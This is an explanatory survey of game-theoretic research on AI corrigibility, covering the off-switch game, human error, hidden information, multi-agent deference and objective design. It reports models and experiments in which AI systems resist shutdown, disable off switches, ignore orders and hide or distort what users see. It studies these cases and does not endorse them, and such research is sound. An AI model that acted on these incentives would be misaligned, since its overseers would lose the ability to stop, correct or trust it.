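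*AssistanceZero* does not guarantee that its AI finds the best policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the AI sees the action and responds, and both receive a payoff between 0 and 1. Even with only ten goals and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, too many to try one by one.

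Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the players earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is false. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the 63 per cent level shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code linking sequences of human actions to AI policies, 100 times as many rounds are enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

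The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The human also has to follow an algorithm, repeatedly computing a plan for both players from all the past goals and then carrying out the human's part, which no real user does. The AI sees the payoff after each round, which makes learning much easier than when the goal is entirely private. The goals can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the AI cannot influence it. This excludes people like Bob, whose ratings change because of what the AI shows him. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the goals can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to what any algorithm can learn.

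### The off-switch game

An AI that needs a human's guidance should also have a reason to let the human stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tested this idea with a very small assistance game. The AI is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI has three choices:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The human gets $U$.
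- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for $U$, or switches the AI off, for 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the AI off when $U$ is negative, so waiting gives the larger of $U$ and 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. Averaging over the AI's beliefs gives

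$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative.

Suppose the AI believes that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the AI waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Although the AI thinks the action is probably good, it does better by letting the human decide.

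This works only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth 2, and the AI would prefer to act. An AI that treats the human as a source of random shutdowns has the same reason to disable the switch. To have a reason to leave the switch working, it has to treat a press as evidence that the action was a bad idea.

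Some current systems interfere with shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment doesn't contradict the off-switch result, since nobody had trained these models to solve an assistance game, but it shows that a capable model won't necessarily treat a shutdown instruction as evidence about what people want.

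### When the human makes mistakes

People don't always choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. They say the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. In the earlier example, waiting is then worth

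$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e.$$

Acting is still worth 4, so waiting is better only if $e$ is below 1/3. If the AI becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 0.333 |
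| 0.667 | 0 | 6.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.333 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the top row, the AI's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. The AI tolerates the most human mistakes in the second row, where it has no preference between acting and switching off. In the bottom row, it already knows the action is good, so asking a perfect human makes no difference, and asking anyone else only risks their blocking it.

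Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly studied a human who makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. This person allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means noisier choices. With $\beta = 10$, they wrongly block an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly allow one worth −20 only about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting is worth.

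If the AI's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\dot\pi(U)\big] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi(U)$ is how fast the probability of permission rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. The first term is what the AI gains because the human's choices track $U$, which grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it at random.

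A designer could try to preserve deference by keeping the AI artificially unsure of its owner's preferences, but an AI with no information about what its owner likes has no basis for choosing which dish to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

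The formula for $\Delta$ requires a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about $U$ and any pattern of mistakes. They show that the AI's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of those two cases. Write $p$ for the first, $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the two averages, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the chances of choosing correctly. Waiting is then worth

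$$p\,r^+u^+ + (1-p)(1-r^-)\,u^-.$$

An assistance-game AI can stop deferring to someone because they are too careful, which is clear only when the two kinds of mistake have separate error rates. In the example, if the human wrongly blocks good actions with probability $e_b$ and wrongly allows bad ones with probability $e_a$, waiting is worth $8 - 8e_b - 4e_a$. If someone stops every bad action but also 60 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the AI bypasses them. Carey and Everitt would count this person as perfectly vigilant, since a vigilant human may ask for shutdown unnecessarily.

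Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as someone who deliberately minimises their own payoff, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic. This objection matters little for a single choice between two options, because any mistake, whatever the reason, means choosing the worse option. Their more serious objection is that the AI in this model never learns the human's preferences from what the human does.

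In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human expresses preferences between options, and the AI uses machine learning to estimate a payoff function from these preferences. They prove that the AI always remains under the supervision of a rational human. If the human is only boundedly rational, the AI must explicitly represent its uncertainty about the payoff function, since an AI with only a single best estimate has no reason to defer.

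Benavoli and colleagues also found that an AI can mistake reasonable indecision for error. Companies commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, with no option to say that the answers can't be compared. People who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow. To the AI, this looks like an error rate of up to one half, which is above the limit in nearly every row of the table. It may therefore stop deferring to people on the questions they haven't settled. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the AI should allow for incomplete preferences.

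### When waiting costs something

The original game lasts one round, and the AI loses nothing by asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on an alignment forum, examines what happens without these assumptions. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions. The human can only approve a proposed action or order a shutdown. The AI proposes the first action, and the human orders a shutdown. The AI would comply in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the second action in the next one.

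Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. If the human orders a shutdown when they could have said "wait", the AI can infer that none of its actions is worth taking. This inference again relies on the human choosing correctly. The post's suggested remedy for human error is to ask only about small, simple steps, but a commenter doubted that people can always judge such steps safely. For example, a person asked to approve individual bits that an AI sends over the internet would not know what they will do.

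Taking small steps also means asking a lot of questions. Few people would want a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. In the off-switch example, a perfect human's answer is worth 4 points to an AI that is 80 per cent sure, 1 point at 95 per cent and 0.2 at 99 per cent. If the human loses half a point in time and trouble by answering, the AI should ask in the first two cases but not in the third, even though the human never makes a mistake.

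An AI that acts without asking may still stop when told to. The off-switch game treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as one option, but they affect human control very differently. If a robot rinses a plate without asking, its owner can still interrupt it. The post also notes that its disobedient AIs usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. It suggests that researchers treat corrigibility as a matter of degree and try to work out how much is enough.

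The off-switch result also depends on assumptions about how the AI makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected payoff and expects to revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, questions the result's decision-theoretic assumptions.

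If the human never makes mistakes, the assumption that the AI maximises expected payoff hardly matters, because waiting is at least as good as either alternative for every value of $U$. The assumption matters more when the human can make mistakes. Suppose the AI judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and the human makes a mistake one time in a thousand. Waiting is worth 7.988 on average, but its worst outcome is −20, so the AI switches itself off. This is safe but useless, and it means that an AI uncertain about the goal may not defer even to an almost perfect human.

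### An AI that learns to disobey

In the off-switch game, the AI's uncertainty about the human's goal is given. In practice, the AI would learn about the goal from what the human tells it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The paper measures obedience as the probability that the AI follows the order, so it covers more than requests to shut down.

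"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that an AI that acts on its best estimate of the human's payoff function does at least as well, on average, as one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the AI can gain by ignoring some orders. The long-run gain is larger with people who make more mistakes, though the AI takes longer to learn what they want. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

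This can happen quickly. Suppose an owner's favourite dish is either soup or a roast, with equal probability, and they ask for the wrong dish on one evening in ten. The payoffs are the same as in the original dinner game. If the owner asks for soup on the first two evenings and a roast on the third, the robot is then 90 per cent sure that they prefer soup, so it ignores the third request and makes soup.

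If the robot's estimate is right, the owner gets a better dinner. But the model assumes the owner's goal never changes. Suppose the owner stops wanting soup after 27 requests for soup and 3 for a roast. The robot treats each new request for a roast as another mistake, and the owner has to ask on 24 evenings in a row before it cooks one.

The AI may also lack the concepts it needs to understand the goal. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, AIs that were missing some of the features that mattered to the human disobeyed more than they should have, and the human could end up worse off than with an AI that simply followed orders. AIs with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. It is therefore safer for a designer who isn't sure what people care about to include too many features than too few.

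Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the AI follows, for example, the first ten orders. It then checks how many of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. An AI that uses maximum likelihood estimation should obey nearly all first orders. If the check shows that it would have obeyed fewer, its model of the human is probably missing features, and it should keep following orders. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

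### When the AI has nothing left to learn

This supports a well-known objection to relying on uncertainty for control. In these games the AI defers to get information, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Even at 95 per cent confidence, the AI stops waiting for a human who makes mistakes more than about one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that their model makes the human's decision the only source of information about the goal. If the AI could find out $U$ some other way, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. In the main example, a free source that always revealed $U$ would be worth 8, more than the $8 - 12e$ the AI gets by waiting for a human who sometimes errs.

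Researchers who work on assistance games accept much of this reasoning but don't necessarily see it as a failure. Milli and colleagues argue that we should eventually want an AI that can tell when to ignore an order. If it really knows that the owner wants soup, the owner would want it to make soup. They recommend erring on the side of obedience until the AI's models are good enough.

Another reply is that people may know things about the world that the AI doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an AI that knows its user's payoff function exactly might be about to do something the user knows to be disastrous. The AI would then still be uncertain about $U$, and the user's decision would still be informative. But this reason to defer weakens as the AI comes to know more about the world than its user does.

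These replies are convincing only if the AI learns the right goal. Milli and colleagues' proof that disobedience eventually produces better outcomes assumes that the AI's estimate converges to the truth. That requires a prior that includes the true goal and an adequate model of human mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the AI can't verify such a model from behaviour alone. An AI with the wrong model can become very confident about the wrong goal, and it would then interpret its user's attempt to switch it off as another mistake.

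A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considered an AI's wrong model of its user a more important problem than human irrationality, because an AI that knew exactly how its user tends to go wrong could still work out what they want. The commenter said assistance games provide only one level of corrigibility, since users can correct the AI's beliefs about their goal but not the assumptions it uses to interpret their corrections.

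The reply to this comment suggested that the AI could use several models of human behaviour at once, since a perfect model seems impossible to build without simulating human minds. This would also let people correct some of the AI's assumptions. But the AI would still need a rule for deciding which model fits, and once it was confident enough in one, it would again have little reason to wait for the human.

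## Wrong beliefs, hidden information and several AIs

The off-switch result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on the human choosing well. It also depends on assuming that the AI's beliefs about the goal are sound, that the human knows whatever the AI knows, and that there is only one AI. Later papers drop these three assumptions one at a time, and in each case the AI sometimes has a reason to bypass the human.

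### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when programmers get the reward function wrong. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) In Carey's game, a parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The human recommends an action, and then the AI chooses.

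The AI has the right reward function in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error makes it calculate the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The AI never considers that its function might be wrong.

An AI with the right function follows the recommendation, because it assumes that the human rarely slips and so learns $\theta$ from what they say. An AI with the sign error prefers the risky action for both values of $\theta$, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. At best, the human gets:

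| AI's reward function | $\theta$ | Probability | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The last row alone costs 2.5 on average, and the whole game is worth −1.05.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the AI with the sign error disobeys it in the one case where the human needs it. Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI starts on the risky action but before any harm is done. An AI with the right function would obey, because it would infer from the order that $\theta$ is 1 and that carrying on is worth −50. The AI with the sign error calculates that carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so it carries on, and the game is still worth −1.05.

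The order has no effect because the AI has ruled out the only good explanation for it, which is that its function has the wrong sign. It calculates that a sensible human would never stop the risky action, so it treats the order as a mistake. If the AI instead gave a 10 per cent chance to a sign error, and thought that the human gives the wrong order one time in 200, an order to stop would raise the probability of a sign error to about 92 per cent. Carrying on would then be worth about −43, so the AI would shut down. A small doubt about the formula is enough here, but an AI that is certain of the formula can ignore the human even when it is very unsure about the value of $\theta$ within it.

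Carey then considered a case where programmers hard-code obedience, so that the AI shuts down when ordered to, whatever it calculates. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one. An AI with the right function takes the safe action, for a payoff of 1, and an AI with a faulty function is shut down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9.

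This works only while the AI can't get around the switch. If another route gives the same reward without letting the human intervene, the faulty AI takes it. It doesn't expect a sensible human to stop it, but a human might do so by mistake, so the route without a switch looks slightly safer. The loss of 50 then occurs again in 5 per cent of cases.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large enough, the AI shuts down even when its function is right, and the game is worth 0. The programmers could instead set the reward equal to what the AI, once it reaches the switch, expects from carrying on. Then, if avoiding the switch would leave the AI slightly worse off, it stays where the human can stop it. But if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, the AI does so and the game is a losing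 one again.

The earlier theorems assume that the AI draws correct conclusions about $\theta$ from what it sees, so they don't cover these games. Carey thought this assumption defeats the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when something else has gone wrong, possibly the AI's beliefs. Carey would rather rely on one small piece of verified code than on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors.

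The size of the loss depends on Carey's numbers. With a sign error in 1 per cent of cases instead of 10, the first game is worth about 1.25, but an AI with the error still ignores the human completely. Carey noted that a wrong prior would do the same damage. The trial period of obedience that Milli and colleagues proposed would catch some errors, but Carey answered that an AI protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others.

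Errors in the AI's model of the human can be harder to notice. Suppose an AI wrongly believes that its user never makes mistakes. It will wait for permission, so it looks perfectly deferential. But if the user approves a harmful action by accident, the AI concludes that the action is good and that it would gain nothing by asking again.

A model of the user that is accurate for small decisions can also be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a user judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and misjudging any step makes their verdict on the whole plan wrong. For a 41-step plan, the verdict will be wrong more than a third of the time. In the earlier example, an AI that was 80 per cent sure of its action stopped waiting for the user when the user's error rate reached one third. An AI that knows how its user's errors add up will therefore act without the user's approval on long plans,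 while one that doesn't will trust that approval too much. To restore deference for the right reasons, the AI needs to model the user's mistakes accurately and ask about plans short enough for the user to judge.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, adds that deference depends on how well calibrated the AI is and on who has which information. The second factor matters even when the AI's beliefs contain no errors.

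### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

The human in the original off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), each player sees only part of the situation. The AI acts, waits or switches itself off based on what it has seen. If it waits, the human decides based on what they have seen. Both still receive the same payoff, and neither makes mistakes.

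In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI writes the code, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. Not running the code is worth 0.

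If the AI always waits, the user must decide whether to run the code without knowing which code the AI has written. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the user agrees. The average over both versions is therefore (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

Even when the user is perfectly rational, the AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, users on version 1.0 refuse and get 0, and users on version 2.0 agree and get 5, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no pair of policies does better. The gain comes from users on version 1.0, who used to refuse legacy code that would have worked, while users on version 2.0 do as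 well as before.

Deferring to the user is optimal again if the AI can tell them which code it has written. The user then allows the two good combinations and refuses the two bad ones, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, always waiting is among the best policies if the AI can pass on everything it has seen, or if it has seen nothing relevant that the human hasn't. Conversely, if the human can tell the AI everything they know, never waiting is among the best policies.

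We might expect that partial improvements would help in proportion, so that a better-informed human would get more deference. Garber and colleagues show that this is false with a second version of the game. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs for running the code:

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
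| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, running unknown code is worth −0.75 on average, so the user refuses. If it starts with 2, the user agrees and gets 3. The AI's best policy is to wait whichever type of code it has, which is worth 1 on average in either case. Running code A without asking would be worth only (1 − 2 + 3)/3, or about 0.67.

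If the user can see the full version number, a user on version 1.1 has a reason to agree, since code B works well there. But the user still can't see the code, so this user also agrees when the AI waits with code A, and gets −2. The average payoff from waiting with code A is now (0 − 2 + 3)/3, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.67 from running it without asking. The AI's best policy is therefore to run code A immediately and ask only about code B. Giving the user more information thus raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33 but makes the AI defer to them less.

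Waiting also informs the user here, because a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from a request for permission that the code is type B. When the user learns more, a different signal may become the most useful, and sending it may require the AI to wait less often. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less.

Better communication can make an AI wait for the human less often if the communication is still incomplete. The full 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* includes games in which giving the AI one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Extra information or messages never lower the payoff of the best pair of policies, so a designer who looked only at the payoff would not notice the problem.

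Ordinary users may not draw such clever inferences from the AI's behaviour. Finding the best pair of policies is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* therefore considers a user who ignores what a request for permission reveals. The AI may still wait less when this user knows more. Giving this user better information can even lower the payoff, so an AI that chose what to show them might have a reason to show them less.

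Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses people only when this raises their payoff can still be a concern, because the payoff function in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, someone may want to be asked before anything touches their files, and a function based only on whether the files are gone leaves that out. They say they don't know how often such examples arise in practice. Their game has one round, and asking carries no penalty. Nayebi keeps the hidden information but changes the AI's objective, and proves that an AI with a small set of separate utility functions remains corrigible in an adapted version of this game.

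### An AI that limits what the human sees

An AI with private information can also influence a decision by controlling what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies AIs that share the human's goal completely. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world but given the human more information.

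An AI without private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it has to install software on a remote machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. The AI's best policy is to reveal the errors by turning logging on. The user then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average is 0.5.

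The result changes when the AI knows something that it can't tell the user. In another example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for programming graphics chips. The AI knows which versions work with the user's other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a user who picks from the full list succeeds one time in four. If the AI hides the other three, the user always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of policies for the user and the AI requires the AI to hide something.

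Whether the user loses information depends on what they know about the AI. If they know only that some versions are missing, the short list is less informative than the full one. But if they know that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the short list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the user and the AI that avoids interference in this second sense, judged by the AI's whole policy instead of a single action. If the AI can tell the user what it knows, it doesn't need to hide anything in either sense. This assumes that the AI loses nothing by sending messages and that the user understands them.

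An AI may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about which company made the processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so the user's choice would reveal only the minor preference if the display were accurate. The AI can make one machine look like a graphics machine, watch which one the user picks, and use what it learns to schedule later jobs.

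This is much closer to deception than shortening a list is, since a user who takes the display at face value will believe something false. Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" because a user who knows the AI's policy can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. Real users seldom know an AI's policy that well. The incentive disappears if the user can state their preferences directly. It also disappears if the user plays optimally, but here that would mean using a prearranged code to choose between two similar machines.

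Human error gives the AI another reason to interfere, even when neither side has private information. In one example, a user has to pick one of two settings for a command, where the worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the better setting and its value, while a summary gives only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. After reading the summary, the user values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7, and picks it about 98 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. After reading the manual, the user picks it 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is then 3.86, so the AI should offer the summary.

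The difference is small and depends on this particular model of error. The AI would have no reason to hold back the manual from a perfectly rational user. But the example shows how an AI could justify simplifying what people see whenever it expects them to choose better as a result.

Interference also weakens vigilance as a safeguard. If the AI controls what a person knows, even a perfectly vigilant person can approve something they would have stopped had they seen more.

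### Two AIs and one human

When several AIs answer to the same person, each has to consider what the others will do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let each of two AIs take one of two actions or ask a human for guidance. They looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which neither AI can do better by changing only its own policy. They call the game corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both AIs to ask.

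If each AI's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, each becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes more rational, just as a single AI does. But the AIs may think they could be in a conflict like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action always depends on the opponent's. In that case, in part of the range that Dable-Heath and colleagues examined, an AI prefers supervision less as the human becomes more rational. Both AIs still ask under some combinations of beliefs and human rationality, so a designer could aim for those.

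They also studied an AI that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human who has seen the attacker's move. If the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, the defender has a reason to ask whenever it is really uncertain which response is better. Asking is never better than acting alone if the human answers at random. The defender is likely to ask less when there are more attackers or more possible actions, because one answer then gives it less information.

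Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether AIs that each defer when alone will also defer together. They first worked out exactly when a single AI defers. Suppose its belief about the value of its action is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\beta$ measure how noisy the human's choices are, as before. The AI waits if and only if

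$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, it waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

In their example, two AIs each control one of a firm's advertising campaigns, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40 per cent of the budget to the first and 60 per cent to the second, so the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the campaigns on their own. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Both want what is best for the firm, and they differ only in their beliefs. Each cell gives the payoff that the first AI expects, followed by the payoff that the second expects:

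| First AI | Second AI acts | Second AI waits | Second AI switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second AI switches itself off, the first expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The second also waits if the first switches itself off, so each AI defers to the manager when it is alone. But if both are waiting, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. The second can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. In the only equilibrium where neither AI randomises, both bypass the manager, even though each would expect a higher payoff if both waited.

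If an AI waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the waiting AI expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would choose this only if it really was best, so waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other AI did. An imperfect manager might choose it wrongly, so each AI acts to prevent that.

Agrawal and colleagues found a test for when this happens. Assuming the second AI acts, the first should consider what its own action would add, $z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$, where $f$ is the value of both actions together. It defers if $z$ meets the single-AI condition for deferring. In the advertising example, $z = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$. The first AI expects $z$ to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It acts because 0.384 is above the limit for deferring, which is half the variance, or 0.16.

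If the values add up, so that $f = u_1 + u_2$, then $z$ is just $u_1$ and the other AI makes no difference. AIs that each defer alone will also defer together, however many there are. This holds only if the values add up exactly. An AI that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it acts. The advertising AIs start close to the limit of 0.5, where small changes matter most. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values.

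AIs that belong to rivals have a further reason not to wait. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AIs detect a threat to undersea cables. If both AIs wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each AI should wait only if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to act, so enough trust between the AIs restores deference. The paper offers this as an illustration, since its formal model has a single shared payoff and the two countries have different ones.

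In all these games, the AIs choose simultaneously and can't communicate. If one country's AI could visibly commit to waiting, the other would do better by waiting too. In the advertising game, the outcome depends on which AI commits first. If the first AI commits before the second, its best choice is to wait, and the second then waits too. If the second AI has to commit first, it launches its campaign, because it expects the first to act either way.

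## Objectives meant to leave the human's decision alone

An AI in an assistance game may stop deferring once it is confident about the human's goal, even if that belief is wrong. Some researchers have instead tried to build deference into the AI's objective, so that it accepts correction whatever it believes about the human. This is hard because an objective that gives the AI a reason to accept correction can easily give it a reason to cause correction too.

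### Why a payoff for outcomes is not enough

Turner (2021), in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, showed the problem in a world with three places, A, B and C. The AI starts at B, plans ten steps ahead, and gets a payoff that depends only on where it ends up. It can use its first move to disable the humans' ability to correct it, and then go anywhere. If it does anything else, the humans correct it, and the correction takes it to one particular place whatever it tries afterwards.

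Turner called the AI strictly corrigible to a correction if disabling the correction is never optimal, and weakly corrigible if at least one optimal policy doesn't disable it. Suppose the correction leads to A. An AI that disables it can still walk to A by itself, so accepting the correction can't be strictly better. It can be equally good only if no place is worth more to the AI than A. People also want to choose the correction later, so the AI has to be weakly corrigible whether the correction leads to A, B or C. Such an AI has to value all three places equally, so it accepts correction only because it is indifferent to where it ends up.

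The payoff could also depend on whether the humans corrected the AI. Suppose any place is worth 2 after a correction and 1 otherwise. The AI then never disables anything. But when the humans see no need for a correction, the AI gains a point if it can manipulate them into making one. A payoff function ranks the final outcomes in the same order whatever the humans were going to do, so it can't make the AI prefer correction only when the humans would have chosen it on their own.

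"VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Turner concluded that an AI can't satisfy those axioms over final outcomes and also be corrigible in the way people want. One reader gave a simpler example, in which a switch sets which end of a hallway a robot heads for. If someone flips the switch and then flips it back, the robot passes the same spot in both directions, which no fixed ranking of positions can explain.

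The example assumes that the humans' correction doesn't depend on the situation. If the correction does depend on it, the AI has less reason to avoid correction, because one of the available corrections may suit its original goal. But it then has more reason to steer the humans towards that correction. Turner also noted that the proof covers only this small world.

Another reader objected that the proof covers only payoffs for the final outcome, and that a function of the whole history could penalise disabling. Turner called this a hacky prohibition and noted that the optimal policies could still include manipulation. The reader answered that such prohibitions may be necessary, since people care about how an AI reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. I would be surprised if any design could avoid this, and the designs below all depend on more than the final outcome.

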